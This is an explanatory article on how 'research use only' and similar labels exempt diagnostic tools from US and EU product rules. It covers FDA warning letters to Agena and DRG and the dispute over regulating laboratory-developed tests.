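# When tools labelled "research" or "experimental" are used for real decisions

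## What a "research" or "experimental" label switches off

Many laws and company policies exempt a tool from their usual requirements while it is labelled "research use only", "pilot", "preview" or "experimental", on the reasoning that nobody outside the test depends on it yet. People often come to depend on it anyway, and medicine has the longest record of this. Agena Bioscience, a San Diego company, sold clinical laboratories a kit that detects mutations in colorectal tumours, marked "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." In June 2021 the company had to warn customers, including a hospital in Texas, that some batches could miss three of the mutations. It did not report the fault to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests. The FDA described the case in a warning letter, *Agena Bioscience, Inc* (2024), and took the position that the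 label did not exempt the company from any requirements. The letter gives only the agency's side, and the FDA named no patient harmed by a wrong result.

A non-production label is any wording a maker uses to declare that a tool is not for real decisions. Consequential use is use in which the tool's output changes what happens to a person, an organisation or a system outside the test. If a scientist runs the Agena kit on stored tumour samples to learn how common a mutation is, that is not consequential use. The use becomes consequential when a doctor chooses a cancer drug because the kit found no mutation. Drift is a tool's gradual move from its exempted use into consequential use while its label stays the same.

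The case for exempting research tools is that product law exists to protect people who rely on a tool and can seldom check it. A doctor who reads "not detected" on a laboratory report cannot tell that the kit lacked an ingredient in one of its wells, as Agena's batches did. The law therefore puts duties on the maker, who can check. Where nobody relies on the tool, those duties cost money and protect no one. They would also be hard to meet, because a research tool may still be changing. FDA's guidance on the label, *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013), gives examples of research-stage products whose makers are still working out settings, purification levels and shelf life, so there is no fixed product to examine. And much of the evidence a regulator wants can come only from people trying out a tool that no regulator has reviewed.

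All of this holds only as long as nobody relies on the tool, and a label cannot guarantee that. The guidance warns that patients may not know their diagnosis came from a research product. The label is on a box in the laboratory, where the patient, who bears the risk, never sees it.

### Promised use, maker and stage

Exemptions differ in the fact on which they depend, and so in how they fail.

Some exemptions depend on a promise about how the product will be used. In the United States, a maker may sell a diagnostic product as research use only (RUO) if it is still in laboratory research, or as investigational use only (IUO) if it is being tested before full marketing. RUO also covers instruments and reagents that scientists use to study something else, such as the gene behind a disease, and these may keep the label permanently. FDA judges the promise by what the maker says and does as well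 as by the label, so a product can lose its exemption even if it hasn't changed.

Others depend on who makes the tool. A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a clinical test that a single certified laboratory designs, makes and uses. Congress set up comprehensive regulation of medical devices in 1976, but FDA mostly chose not to enforce the rules against LDTs, a practice regulators call enforcement discretion. The agency gave its original reasons in the preamble to *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), a rule that would have phased the practice out. In the 1970s laboratories made these tests in small numbers for local patients, and specialists ran them in the institution that treated those patients. Patients relied on LDTs from the start, and the closeness of maker, doctor and patient took the place of the unenforced duties. A federal court vacated the 2024 rule in March 2025,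 and FDA restored the old wording that September with *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025). The European Union has a comparable exemption for in-house devices, which a health institution makes and uses itself.

An exemption can also depend on a product's stage of development. Under EU product law, duties begin when a product is placed on the market (first supplied to others) or put into service (first used, including by its maker). The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system before either event. The date of such an event is easier to check than a motive, provided that somebody notices when it happens. A tool that stays in "preview" for years while thousands of people use it may have no obvious day on which the preview ended.

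### The duties that lapse

An exemption rarely removes everything. An RUO kit must still bear its warning, and a laboratory that makes its own test still needs a certificate. The duties that usually go are these:

| Duty | What the maker must do | What is missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and listing | Tell the regulator where it makes devices and which ones | An inventory, so inspectors do not know where to look |
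| Incident reporting | Report harmful malfunctions, and corrections that reduce a health risk | The pattern across many users, each of whom sees only a few errors |
| Design and manufacturing controls | Follow set practices for production and for changes to the design | Assurance that this month's batch works like last month's |
| Premarket review | Submit evidence before sale | An outside check before people begin to rely on the tool |
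| Information for users | State the intended use, limitations and performance | The facts a doctor needs to choose between tests |

The duties work together, as a case FDA described in the 2024 preamble shows. Several manufacturers had reported wrong results from immunoassays, tests that use antibodies to measure a substance. FDA pooled the reports and found that high doses of biotin, a common dietary supplement, were interfering with the chemistry. A single laboratory might have seen one odd result and blamed the sample. FDA then used its register of devices to find the affected tests, and the makers redesigned them. Laboratory-made tests could have had the same flaw, but they were not in the register, so FDA could not tell which ones to look at.

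Some people defend the exemptions because restoring the duties is expensive. FDA estimated that the 2024 rule would cost about $1.29 billion a year and bring benefits of about $3.51 billion, but the ranges around these estimates are so wide that they overlap. When FDA withdrew the rule's text, it added that its figures left out any effect on innovation in laboratory-developed tests.

### What FDA and CLIA each check

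A laboratory that uses an exempt test on patients is still regulated under a separate US law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). It must hold the right certificate before it accepts human samples, according to FDA's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)*. Three federal agencies share the programme. One of them, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), regulates the laboratories and sets quality standards for the accuracy, reliability and timeliness of their results.

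FDA examines the test, and CLIA inspectors examine the laboratory that runs it. A laboratory with trained staff and well-calibrated machines could precisely measure a blood marker that has no connection with the disease. It could satisfy its CLIA inspectors, and its reports would still be useless to a patient. Shuren and Hughes (2024), writing for the two agencies in *FDA and CMS Statement*, said that CMS lacks the expertise to assure that tests work. They were arguing for the rule that the court later vacated, and against people who wanted to expand CLIA instead, but CMS had little to gain from playing down its own competence.

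CLIA has its own research exemption, which depends on what the laboratory reports. Under the regulations (*Laboratory Requirements*, in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), a research laboratory is exempt if it tests human specimens but does not report patient-specific results for diagnosis, prevention, treatment or health assessment. *Research Testing and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Regulations* (CMS, 2014) gives two examples. A laboratory that reports only group summaries, such as "10 out of 30 participants were positive for gene X", may be exempt. "Participant A was positive for gene X" is patient-specific. If a laboratory reports a result like that, and someone could use it in care, CMS generally presumes that CLIA applies unless there is evidence to the contrary.

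This comes close to a working test for consequential use. An inspector can settle most cases from the reports the laboratory sent out and the names on them, without establishing what anybody intended. FDA's inquiry into RUO products is harder because it depends on the maker's purpose.

### Four routes of drift

Clinical laboratories often turn to research kits on their own initiative, when a kit works and no cleared test exists or the cleared one is worse. Many build their own tests from research-use-only (RUO) products, a practice that FDA has long condemned, as Malone reported in *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation*. Two exemptions then apply. The kit escapes review because its maker sold it for research, and the finished test escapes because a laboratory made it, so the patient gets a result from a test that no outsider has reviewed. It may also be hard to hold the kit's maker responsible.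 The law firm Epstein Becker Green noted that FDA's final 2013 guidance dropped draft wording that had seemed to make companies police their laboratory customers. Companies still run a risk when they take direct steps to encourage clinical use.

Some makers do take such steps. Agena's user guide included instructions for interpreting the kit's reports, and its website carried praise for the underlying instrument from a state newborn screening programme. According to FDA, the company had also replaced an earlier, cleared test system with the one it marketed as research use only. This kind of drift looks more like a business practice than neglect. The law firm Covington (2025) summarised a similar allegation that FDA made in 2025 about a salivary cortisol kit from DRG Instruments. The label has also spread beyond diagnostics. Legal 500's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO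 Peptides* (2026) describes warning letters and a criminal prosecution over peptides offered online as "research use only".

Drift can also happen when the tool and its purpose stay the same but the volume grows. Suppose a test gives a wrong answer for one patient in a hundred. At 200 patients a year it makes two errors, and the pathologist who runs it probably knows both patients' doctors. At 200,000 it makes 2,000 errors, scattered over hospitals whose staff have never met the people who made the test, so the informal checks that justified the exemption are gone. FDA argued in 2024 that LDTs had followed this course, from local tests to nationwide businesses.

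The remaining route to harm is a tool's connection to other systems. Laboratories connect many LDTs to the information systems that hold patient records, and FDA warned that an attacker could use a test to get into those systems. Researchers have already shown that hackers can alter medical results. FDA also found security flaws in certain laboratory instruments and issued two public notices, because laboratories that had built tests on the research-only versions might not have known that those versions had the same flaws. The agency described no actual break-in through these flaws. A connected tool can do harm even if everyone ignores its output, so keeping research results out of patient care deals with only part of the problem.

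### Where "research" brings more oversight

The word "research" lowers the level of scrutiny in product law but raises it in the ethics of research on human beings. The founding US document in that field is *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission completed in 1978 after public anger over abuses in medical experiments. The government published it in 1979. One of its examples is the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor rural Black men to keep observing the disease.

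The commission separated practice from research by purpose. Practice means interventions designed solely to benefit an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research means activity designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge, usually described in a formal protocol with an objective and a set of procedures. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a segregation model. The commission knew that the two often occur together, and it required review of any activity that included an element of research. It also held that "experimental" does not mean the same thing as "research". A surgeon who tries a new technique on one patient has departed from standard practice without necessarily doing research, although the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally researched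 early on.

An ethics board normally reviews the research; in the United States, this is an institutional review board (IRB). Subjects must also give informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Most codes require researchers to disclose the purpose, procedures, risks, expected benefits and alternatives, and the right to withdraw. The commission thought the ordinary medical standard of disclosure was too low for research, because volunteers take on risks that their own care does not require. It proposed disclosing what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know.

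A research label lifts product rules and triggers research rules, but both protect the person who is exposed. Product rules protect patients who rely on a finished product, and research rules protect people whom researchers study. Patients can lose both protections when the maker calls a kit a research product and the hospital regards the test as ordinary care. The product duties lapse, nobody asks the patient for research consent, and no board reviews the test. Anyone who doubts a research label can start by asking for the protocol and the consent forms. If patients are receiving results and neither exists, the claim that the tool is used only for research is very hard to sustain.

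CMS stated in *Research Testing and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Regulations* that ethics boards have no authority to decide whether CLIA applies. Even if a study has a protocol, signed consent and a board's approval, its laboratory will in most cases need a CLIA certificate before it tells a participant their result for a particular gene.

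## Checking whether a "research use only" label is true

When a laboratory claims to do only research, an inspector can read the reports it sends out. But a manufacturer may ship the same product to a university and a hospital in one week, and nothing on the box shows what the buyer will do with it. Under US law, the truth of a "research use only" (RUO) label therefore depends on what the manufacturer intended. FDA has to infer that from websites, manuals, sales records and the answers staff give to inspectors.

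### The conditions behind the label

The exemption depends on two regulations that refer to each other. A company that wants to study an unreviewed device on people must normally follow FDA's rules for device investigations, part 812 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR). Section 812.2(c)(3) frees studies of diagnostic products from nearly all of those rules if the company complies with a labelling rule, 21 CFR 809.10(c), and the testing meets four conditions. The testing must be non-invasive, must not need a risky invasive procedure to obtain the sample, and must not deliberately put energy into the subject's body. Nobody may use the test to diagnose without confirming the result by an established method.

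Under the labelling rule, if a product is in the laboratory research phase of development and nobody represents it as an effective diagnostic product, all its labelling must prominently state: "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." If a company is shipping a product for testing before full marketing, for example to compare it with a test that doctors already use, the wording is: "For Investigational Use Only. The performance characteristics of this product have not been established."

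The label is one of several conditions for exemption, and FDA wrote in its 2013 guidance that merely placing it on a product does not exempt the product from any requirements.

A product that fails these conditions is an ordinary medical device whose maker has skipped the usual regulatory steps. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it is "misbranded" if its labelling is false or misleading (section 502(a)) or if the maker did not give FDA the required notice, known as a 510(k), before selling it (section 502(o)). It is "adulterated" (section 501(f)) if FDA has not cleared it and the maker has neither premarket approval, which requires a fuller review, nor an approved exemption for an investigation.

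An uncontaminated, well-made and accurate kit can still be "adulterated" in this sense. FDA has to show that the maker intended the kit for diagnosis and did not submit it for review, but not that the test gives wrong answers or harmed a patient.

### FDA's list of evidence

"Objective intent" is the legal phrase for the intent an outsider could infer from what those responsible for the label say and how they distribute the product. In its 2013 guidance, FDA said it would look at the totality of the circumstances, and its examples work fairly well as a checklist.

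| Where to look | Consistent with the label | In conflict with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Website, advertising, talks | Research uses, with the warning shown | Performance claims, clinical information or product names that suggest diagnosis; talks on clinical uses without the warning |
| Sales force | Calls on laboratories that do research | Routine calls on clinical laboratories that do no research, by a company that makes only RUO products |
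| Technical support | Repairs, maintenance, software updates | Help with validating a clinical test |
| Instructions | Mixing proportions, incubation times, storage | Guidance on what a result means for a patient |

A maker also contradicts its label by suggesting that a clinical laboratory could validate the kit and offer it as the laboratory's own test.

Some of these items matter more than others. An open clinical claim may be enough on its own to show that the label is false. Sales history counts only in combination with other conduct. For example, FDA is likely to disbelieve an RUO label if the company used to sell the reagent for clinical use and still calls on the same clinical laboratories after relabelling it. How much instructions matter depends on the kind of product. A kit still in development may need none because its design is not settled, but a scientist who buys a finished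 reagent to study a gene needs to know how to use it.

The guidance is not binding, and FDA attached no scores to the items, so a company can't work out in advance how much clinical business it may do before the label becomes false. Mullen and Gibbs, lawyers at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, which advises device and diagnostics companies, made this complaint when the guidance came out, writing in *CDRH Issues Final Guidance on Research Use Only and Investigational Use Only* (2013) that the practical meaning of "totality" remained to be seen.

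### Whether knowing counts as intending

FDA's 2011 draft guidance, *Commercially Distributed In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only*, took more than two years to finalize, mostly because it proposed to treat a maker's knowledge of its customers as evidence of the maker's own intent. Its list of suspicious practices included selling to clinical laboratories that the maker "knows, or has reason to know" use the product for diagnosis, and supporting that work. In a separate answer, FDA wrote that a maker who learns that a laboratory is diagnosing patients with a research-use-only product should stop selling to that laboratory or meet the full requirements for a diagnostic product.

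FDA cited a serious potential risk to public health. Laboratories were using RUO products on patients, even though the makers did not have to follow good manufacturing practice and nobody had established how well the products performed. FDA also knew that many manufacturers and distributors were aware of this use.

Companies and their lawyers objected on legal grounds. BIO, the US biotechnology industry's trade association, told FDA that its reading of "intended use" conflicted with the law and went beyond the agency's own past interpretation. BIO also thought the draft defined research too narrowly and feared that enforcement would hold back innovative work. Mullen and Gibbs, whose firm had also asked FDA to remove the idea, argued that the agency had always judged intent by the manufacturer's conduct and was now judging it by the customer's. They read the draft as requiring a maker to stop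 sales once it had reason to know of clinical use, even if it had never made a clinical claim. That goes a little further than the draft, which advised makers to stop selling if they actually knew and mentioned "reason to know" only in its list of evidence. But the worry was realistic, because a company that ships kits to a hospital laboratory nearly always has some reason to suspect clinical use.

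FDA received 55 sets of comments and also faced political pressure. In August 2013 a member of Congress introduced the Medical Testing Availability Act, which would have limited the agency's power to stop such sales, according to *FDA Removes Controversial Provision from Final Guidance on IVDs* (2013) from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs. At a House hearing on 15 November 2013, Representative Michael Burgess asked Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, if he had evidence that RUO products had harmed patients. According to Mullen and Gibbs, Shuren said he knew of companies promoting such products for diagnosis but had no evidence of harm. He also told the committee that FDA had understood that it must remove the phrase "reason to know". The final guidance, dated 25 November, left out both the phrase and the advice to stop selling. The trade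 publication Clinica reported that the industry broadly welcomed it.

Shuren's answer weakened FDA's case more than it should have. Exempt makers don't have to report malfunctions, so harm from RUO kits would be hard to find even if it were common.

The legal objection is stronger. A company can foresee that some buyers will misuse its product without wanting them to, and a rule that treated foreseeing misuse as intending it would hold the company responsible for decisions it does not control. The objection weakens as sales continue. If a firm sells kits every month for years to a laboratory that only tests patients, those sales depend on clinical use, and it is hard to argue that the firm merely foresees that use.

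FDA still considers a maker's knowledge, but now as support for other evidence. RAPS noticed that the final text still lists the "distribution and use" of a product among the circumstances to consider. The text also keeps the example of a sales force that calls on laboratories doing no research, and a company can hardly run such a sales force without knowing who its customers are. FDA's two most recent letters on RUO diagnostics show how the agency uses this knowledge.

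### Agena: the maker's own words

FDA inspected Agena in June 2023, sent its warning letter on 21 March 2024 and posted the letter on 2 April. The colorectal cancer kit, the iPLEX HS Colon Panel, runs on Agena's MassARRAY instrument, which also carried the "research use only" statement.

Agena's director of regulatory affairs and quality told the inspector that the company sold the instrument and its panels to companies that analyse patient samples for clinical diagnosis, and FDA listed this first in its evidence. Distribution records and a customer list showed shipments to clinical testing laboratories. FDA also cited the notice about missed mutations, in which Agena promised to try not to disturb the laboratory's workflow. FDA found no sign that the Texas hospital wanted the reagents for research.

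The rest of the evidence came from Agena's website, which advertised detection of more than 80 "clinically relevant variants" in five genes. The site also carried a story about a hospital system that used the panels to profile patients' tumours, with a link to the product page. The claims were still there when FDA last looked at the site on 20 March 2024, nine months after the inspection and the day before it signed the letter.

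Several of these items are ambiguous on their own. A cancer researcher also wants to find clinically relevant variants, and the website's description of the panel as a tool for "tumor profiling studies" would fit a research product. The customer list alone would show only that clinical laboratories had bought the kit. The director's statement is much harder to explain away, and the hospital's story shows that Agena knew about the clinical use and advertised it. FDA concluded that on many occasions Agena had shipped the products for purposes other than an investigation, and that it had represented them as effective diagnostics. On those findings, Agena failed the two conditions of the labelling rule that the printed warning cannot satisfy.

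FDA therefore called the panel adulterated, because it had no premarket approval or investigational exemption, and misbranded, because Agena had sent no 510(k). It added a further misbranding charge because Agena had not reported the fault. It did not use section 502(a), the provision on false labelling. Agena had clearance for an earlier test, but that test looked for two mutations linked to blood clots, so the clearance would not have covered a cancer panel. FDA asked the company to stop the violations at once and reply within 15 business days, and warned of possible seizure, injunction and fines. By then, nearly three years had passed since Agena told its customers about the false negatives.

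### DRG: signed certificates

DRG Instruments, a company in Marburg, Germany, had signed letters from some of its customers acknowledging that the product was for research only. Agena's letter does not mention any such documents.

Makers have collected such certificates since the early 1990s. Mullen and Gibbs trace the practice to a draft policy in which FDA proposed certification programmes. Many companies set them up, but FDA never finalised the policy. The agency left certificates out of its 2011 draft guidance and brought them back in the final 2013 guidance, but gave them little weight. A programme is one factor to consider, and it does not relieve the maker of responsibility for its own labelling and distribution.

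FDA's *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025), a warning letter dated 31 March 2025, concerned a kit that measures the hormone cortisol in saliva. DRG sold one version labelled for diagnosis, which FDA had cleared in 2005, and one labelled RUO. DRG later switched the diagnostic version to a different antibody and lowered the upper limit of its measuring range from 80 to 30 nanograms per millilitre. Doctors often use such tests on people whose cortisol is above 30, and FDA feared that doctors using the changed kit could miss Cushing syndrome, a disease of excess cortisol, or diagnose it in healthy people. In 2017 FDA told DRG that the change needed a new clearance and moved to stop the kits at the border. DRG never obtained the clearance. In November 2024 inspectors found that the RUO version had the same type of antibody and the same narrow range as the changed diagnostic version.

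FDA did not accuse DRG of creating the RUO version to get around the import ban, and the letter gives no date for its launch. Still, any inspector would look closely at a research label on a kit nearly identical to one blocked from import.

The inspector found clear evidence on DRG's website that the company was promoting its RUO kit for diagnosis. The site described the kit as an assay for "in vitro diagnostic measurement" and listed "diagnosis of systemic/local conditions" as an application. Among the advantages it listed for DRG's saliva kits were that patients could perform the test themselves and that sampling was easy in babies. Customer records showed sales to several clinical analysis companies, with no indication that they also did research.

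FDA's use of the instruction leaflet is less convincing. The leaflet told people not to eat, drink or brush their teeth for 30 minutes before giving saliva, and it explained how to run quality controls. FDA argued that a kit in the laboratory research phase does not need this information, which is reasonable for a kit whose design is still changing. But a psychologist who measures stress hormones in volunteers also needs clean samples and working controls, and FDA's own guidance allows RUO products to be used for that sort of research. Sampling instructions are therefore much weaker evidence that a label is false than a claim about diagnosis is.

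DRG gave the inspector copies of its customers' certificates and admitted that one customer had never sent one. FDA found strong signs on the customers' websites that they were doing clinical diagnostic testing, and decided that the kit was intended for diagnosis. It also moved to stop both versions at the border until DRG dealt with the violations.

The certificates failed because they showed what the customers had promised, while FDA was asking what DRG meant to sell and to whom. They could have helped if the customers had plausibly been research laboratories, but FDA disproved them with a check that DRG could have made itself at no cost. If nobody compares a certificate with the customer's actual business, it is mostly evidence that the maker foresaw the problem.

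Gonzalez and Mullen, writing for the same firm as Mullen and Gibbs, pointed out in *FDA Abandons Its Defense of the LDT Rule* (2025) that FDA's letter had relied on the sales together with the promotional claims. They did not share some lawyers' worry that FDA had quietly revived the 2011 idea and would now punish makers for selling to the wrong people. No RUO letter described here rests on sales alone.

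### How rarely FDA acts

Gonzalez and Mullen counted five warning letters to makers of RUO products between the November 2013 guidance and June 2025, and only two, to Agena and DRG, came in the last five years. By comparison, FDA issued 45 device warning letters of all kinds in 2024 and 59 in 2025, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026). It is hard to work out what the rules mean from at most one letter a year, as the law firm Mintz (2024) pointed out when the Agena letter appeared.

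The DRG letter led to speculation that FDA was changing course. FDA signed it on the day a federal court struck down the agency's rule on laboratory-developed tests, and tighter control of RUO components offered an indirect way to regulate those tests. A legal commentary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, left open whether the letter was part of a trend or an outlier.

So far it looks like an outlier. Covington's quarterly summaries of device warning letters from July 2025 to June 2026 highlight no other RUO diagnostic kit. The summaries cover only notable allegations in letters that FDA had posted by early September 2026, so a minor case or a letter posted later could be missing.

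The closest case is FDA's November 2025 letter to Physitemp Instruments, described in Covington's update for early 2026. Physitemp makes implantable temperature probes and told FDA that customers used them mainly in general laboratory research and not in humans. FDA replied that the company had not assessed the risk of human use from "ambiguous labeling". Its evidence included a complaint from a customer who asked for a replacement probe because "patients" were coming. This is close to the 2011 "reason to know" standard, since the complaint contained no clinical claim by Physitemp. However, FDA did not call the probes medical devices, and Covington's lawyers wondered why the agency had raised the matter at all.

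In early 2026, FDA put more effort into a different component of laboratory testing, the kits people use to collect their own blood for HIV tests. It sent five letters about these kits because it considers such a kit a device itself, even when the laboratory that supplies it uses a test the laboratory developed.

There may be so few RUO cases partly because FDA seldom has reason to visit the companies. FDA already knew of Agena and DRG because it had cleared an earlier product from each and had warned DRG before, though two cases can't prove a pattern. A firm that has sold only RUO kits has no clearance and is usually missing from FDA's register, so inspectors would need to get a tip-off or happen to see its website to find it.

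### Kits that laboratories buy quietly

FDA's test works on companies that advertise clinical use, help laboratories with it, or admit to it, but not on companies that say nothing. Suppose two firms each sell 10,000 identical RUO tests a year to the same hospital. One has a web page on diagnosing patients, and the other has a plain catalogue entry and a warning. FDA has a case against the first firm and, under the 2013 guidance, very little against the second, although the patients face the same risk. The first firm could also take down its page and keep the hospital's business.

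Quiet purchase is probably the larger part of the problem. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA and RUO* (2024), a blog post on the Agena letter, called the practice common and the letter unusual. The guidance is addressed to manufacturers and gives laboratories no direct instructions, although G2 Intelligence's *Final FDA Guidance on RUO, IUO Products Raises Compliance Concerns for Labs* (2015) warned them of possible knock-on effects.

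The rule also gives an advantage to makers that don't know how customers use their products. Agena's director answered the inspector's question candidly, and the answer became the first item of evidence against the company. A maker that never asks its customers has less to admit. The "reason to know" standard would have removed that advantage, which is the best argument for it.

If makers had been required to stop selling RUO products to laboratories that used them for diagnosis, patients would have had no test where no cleared one exists. Mullen and Gibbs suggested that heavy restrictions could harm public health for this sort of reason. Shuren told the committee that where FDA had acted against makers who promoted RUO products for diagnosis, a cleared or approved test for the same use had been available. As a middle course, a duty to stop selling that applied only in that situation would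 leave patients with a reviewed alternative and would still cover makers who choose not to ask how laboratories use their products.

Someone with access to the maker's files can check a label more thoroughly than FDA does. They can compare the customer list with the customers' websites, as FDA did with DRG's. They can also read complaint files for any mention of patients, because customers write complaints without thinking about the label. For customers whose websites don't show how they use the product, the most useful step is to ask a few of the largest whether they report results on named individuals. A maker's website can give no hint of clinical use while its biggest customer sends those results to doctors every day.

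## Deciding whether an old exemption still fits: laboratory-developed tests

When a hospital buys a research kit, its laboratory often builds the kit into a laboratory-developed test (LDT). FDA based its exemption for these tests on what laboratories were like in the 1970s and did not require them to promise anything in return. Laboratories have changed a good deal since, and in 2024 FDA concluded that they had changed too much and issued a rule to end the exemption. A court struck the rule down eleven months later, and the exemption is now harder to remove than before FDA tried.

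### Laboratories in the 1970s and now

The exemption developed through practice, so no founding document lists its conditions. The reasons for it come from FDA's later accounts. In the preamble to the 2024 rule, FDA compared the laboratories of the 1970s with those of today.

| | After 1976 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Small numbers | Often very large numbers in a single laboratory |
| Patients | The local community | Often people across the country, through national marketing |
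| Purpose | Rare diseases and other local needs, or tests much like well-known standard ones | More often screening for common diseases, diagnosing cancer or heart disease, and choosing treatment |
| Method | Specialists working by hand | Increasingly, complex instruments and software, which may also interpret the result |
| Who uses the result | Doctors in the institution that treats the patient | Often doctors in a different institution from the laboratory |
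| Components | Products legally sold for clinical use | More often products not legally sold for clinical use, such as research-use-only kits |

FDA gave no percentages for any of this. It relied on published accounts and its staff's experience, and it had almost no way to count the tests because laboratories did not have to register them.

Some of the changes may have improved the tests. A machine does not get tired, and a laboratory that runs a test 200,000 times a year has more data on it than one that runs it 200 times. But at a national laboratory, the people who make a test no longer work closely with the doctors who use it. In comments on FDA's draft rule, hospital laboratory directors described how working closely with doctors helps them catch errors. One gets three to ten questions a week from doctors, who call when a result makes no sense. Another occasionally sees patients whom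 the hospital and a distant commercial laboratory have tested at nearly the same time, often with conflicting results. The director can take a new sample, look at the scans and talk to the doctor, but the commercial laboratory often never learns of the conflict. These directors wanted FDA to spare their own laboratories, and they did not say how many errors they catch this way, but their explanation is plausible.

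FDA continued to exempt tests that still had the features of older tests it considered most protective, calling them "1976-Type LDTs". Specialists perform these tests by hand, with components legally sold for clinical use, in the one laboratory that designed them. An example is a tissue stain prepared and interpreted without automation. The exemption does not require low volume or local patients, although both were part of the original justification. A national company could in principle run a manual test on any number of patients and stay exempt.

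Because the exemption was never clearly written down, laboratories also went beyond it. Some sold tests as LDTs even though they had not designed, made and used them in a single laboratory. Others ran clinical studies of risky tests without first applying to FDA, though the agency had generally expected them to apply. FDA attributed at least some of this to confusion about its policy. The agency had never exempted tests that screen blood donors, tests for a declared public health emergency, or tests sold directly to consumers. One reason for the exemption does not apply to these consumer tests, because no doctor stands between the laboratory and the patient.

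### What the missing register costs

Nobody knows how many LDTs there are. FDA estimated that 1,181 laboratories offered about 79,114 of them and would add about 10,013 a year. Papagiannopoulos quotes these figures from FDA's economic analysis in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a legal commentary on the case that ended the rule. After talking to CMS, which runs the federal laboratory programme under CLIA, and the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, FDA understood that neither collects this information for all LDTs.

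In the biotin case, FDA's register did not cover laboratory-made tests, and in 2024 FDA wrote that laboratories might still be giving patients wrong results because of the supplement.

A careful laboratory could easily miss the problem on its own. Suppose biotin spoils one result in 5,000. A laboratory that runs the test 1,000 times a year would see one bad result every five years. Forty such laboratories reporting to the same office would produce about eight a year, and someone there might notice that the patients all took the same supplement. FDA has staff who read the malfunction reports for each type of test from all makers, whereas CLIA inspectors generally follow up complaints one laboratory at a time.

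The lack of reports also made it harder to argue about the exemption. Some commenters told FDA that its evidence of bad tests was largely anecdotal and asked for several conclusive, high-quality studies. FDA answered that it had learned of the problems even though laboratories did not have to report them, and that the law requires only a reasonable judgment on the evidence available. The commenters were right that the evidence was thin, but as with research-use-only kits, this was partly because exempt makers did not have to report errors.

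### Evidence that some laboratory tests are poor

FDA listed LDTs that had raised public health concerns in a memorandum, sorted by the year someone first identified the problem. There were 4 from 2008 to 2011, 10 from 2012 to 2015, 15 from 2016 to 2019 and 23 from 2020 to 2023. This may be a growing trend, as FDA described it, but the number of tests also grew, and FDA may have looked harder in the later years. Fifty-two cases out of tens of thousands of tests can't show how common bad tests are.

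One entry describes a test that tracks how much cancer remains in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The laboratory applied for clearance in 2021. According to FDA, it sent no data on interfering substances or on the smallest amount of disease the test could detect, and it checked sample stability on one specimen, though FDA recommends at least ten. The laboratory withdrew its application and later told the agency that it had demonstrated the detection limit, that leading journals had published studies of its technique, and that the test had become standard of care. FDA replied that one of the laboratory's three supporting papers was only a feasibility study, another used a version of the test that worked differently, and the third concerned a different disease. Doctors were already relying on the test during this dispute.

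New York State comes closest to checking LDTs routinely. Its laboratory programme reviews whether a test measures accurately and whether the result means what the laboratory claims. High-risk tests need its approval before laboratories can use them on samples from the state. The programme told FDA that, for more than half of the tests, the original application was not enough for approval. It listed design flaws, inadequate validation data and process problems, and said that one test had an error that would have endangered patients.

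This figure covers first attempts. Reviewers then ask for more information, sometimes several times, and the programme's comment does not separate laboratories that left out paperwork from those whose tests did not work. The figure therefore does not show that more than half of all LDTs are inaccurate. However, these laboratories knew that an expert would read their applications. Elsewhere in the country, laboratories can generally start using a test without this review, and FDA was aware that some may offer one version of a test for New York samples and another for everyone else.

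Pfeifer and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between LDTs and an approved kit. According to FDA, 19 laboratories used their own tests to look for mutations that help doctors choose a cancer drug. All of them received the same samples. Some samples imitated preserved tumour tissue, and others were "dry", meaning data files that tested only the analysis. The laboratory that ran the approved kit reported every variant correctly. Seven of the 19 did the same, three made fewer than five errors, and nine made five or more.

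Zehir and colleagues reanalysed the study using the methods of CAP's proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends laboratories samples with known answers. They found that eight laboratories reported everything correctly and four made more than five errors. They called this excellent performance, but FDA disagreed. The new scoring put far fewer laboratories in the worst group, although the cut-offs are not quite the same, and hardly changed the number of perfect scores. In both analyses, more than half of the laboratories got at least one variant wrong.

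The study shows that some laboratories' tests miss mutations that affect treatment. But the comparison favoured the approved kit, because laboratories had to find the variants the kit was designed to find. Only one laboratory ran the kit, so the study doesn't show how well the kit would have done in 19 ordinary laboratories.

FDA also cited the COVID-19 pandemic, when it expected laboratories to apply for emergency authorisation. The agency said many did not know what adequate validation looked like, and the data they sent often fell short even of its relaxed emergency standard. A commenter from an academic medical centre said laboratories had instead deliberately sent minimal data to get FDA's feedback on how to proceed. They were also short of reagents and under pressure to expand testing overnight, so these applications provide little evidence about their usual work.

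### Evidence that laboratory tests match approved kits

The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a professional society whose members develop and run many LDTs, takes the opposite view. AMP (2026) wrote in a September letter to CMS that proficiency tests had shown excellent performance by laboratory-developed molecular tests for a decade or more. Among its sources is a paper by Kim and colleagues in *JAMA Oncology* (2018), which used CAP's proficiency tests to compare LDTs with FDA-approved assays for mutations in the cancer genes BRAF, EGFR and KRAS.

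FDA had already rejected evidence from proficiency testing in 2024. It argued that the samples are artificial and fairly easy, and that they do not cover the whole procedure from taking the sample to reporting the result. Laboratories also know they are being tested. Averages across many laboratories can hide a few bad ones, and a patient depends on one test in one laboratory.

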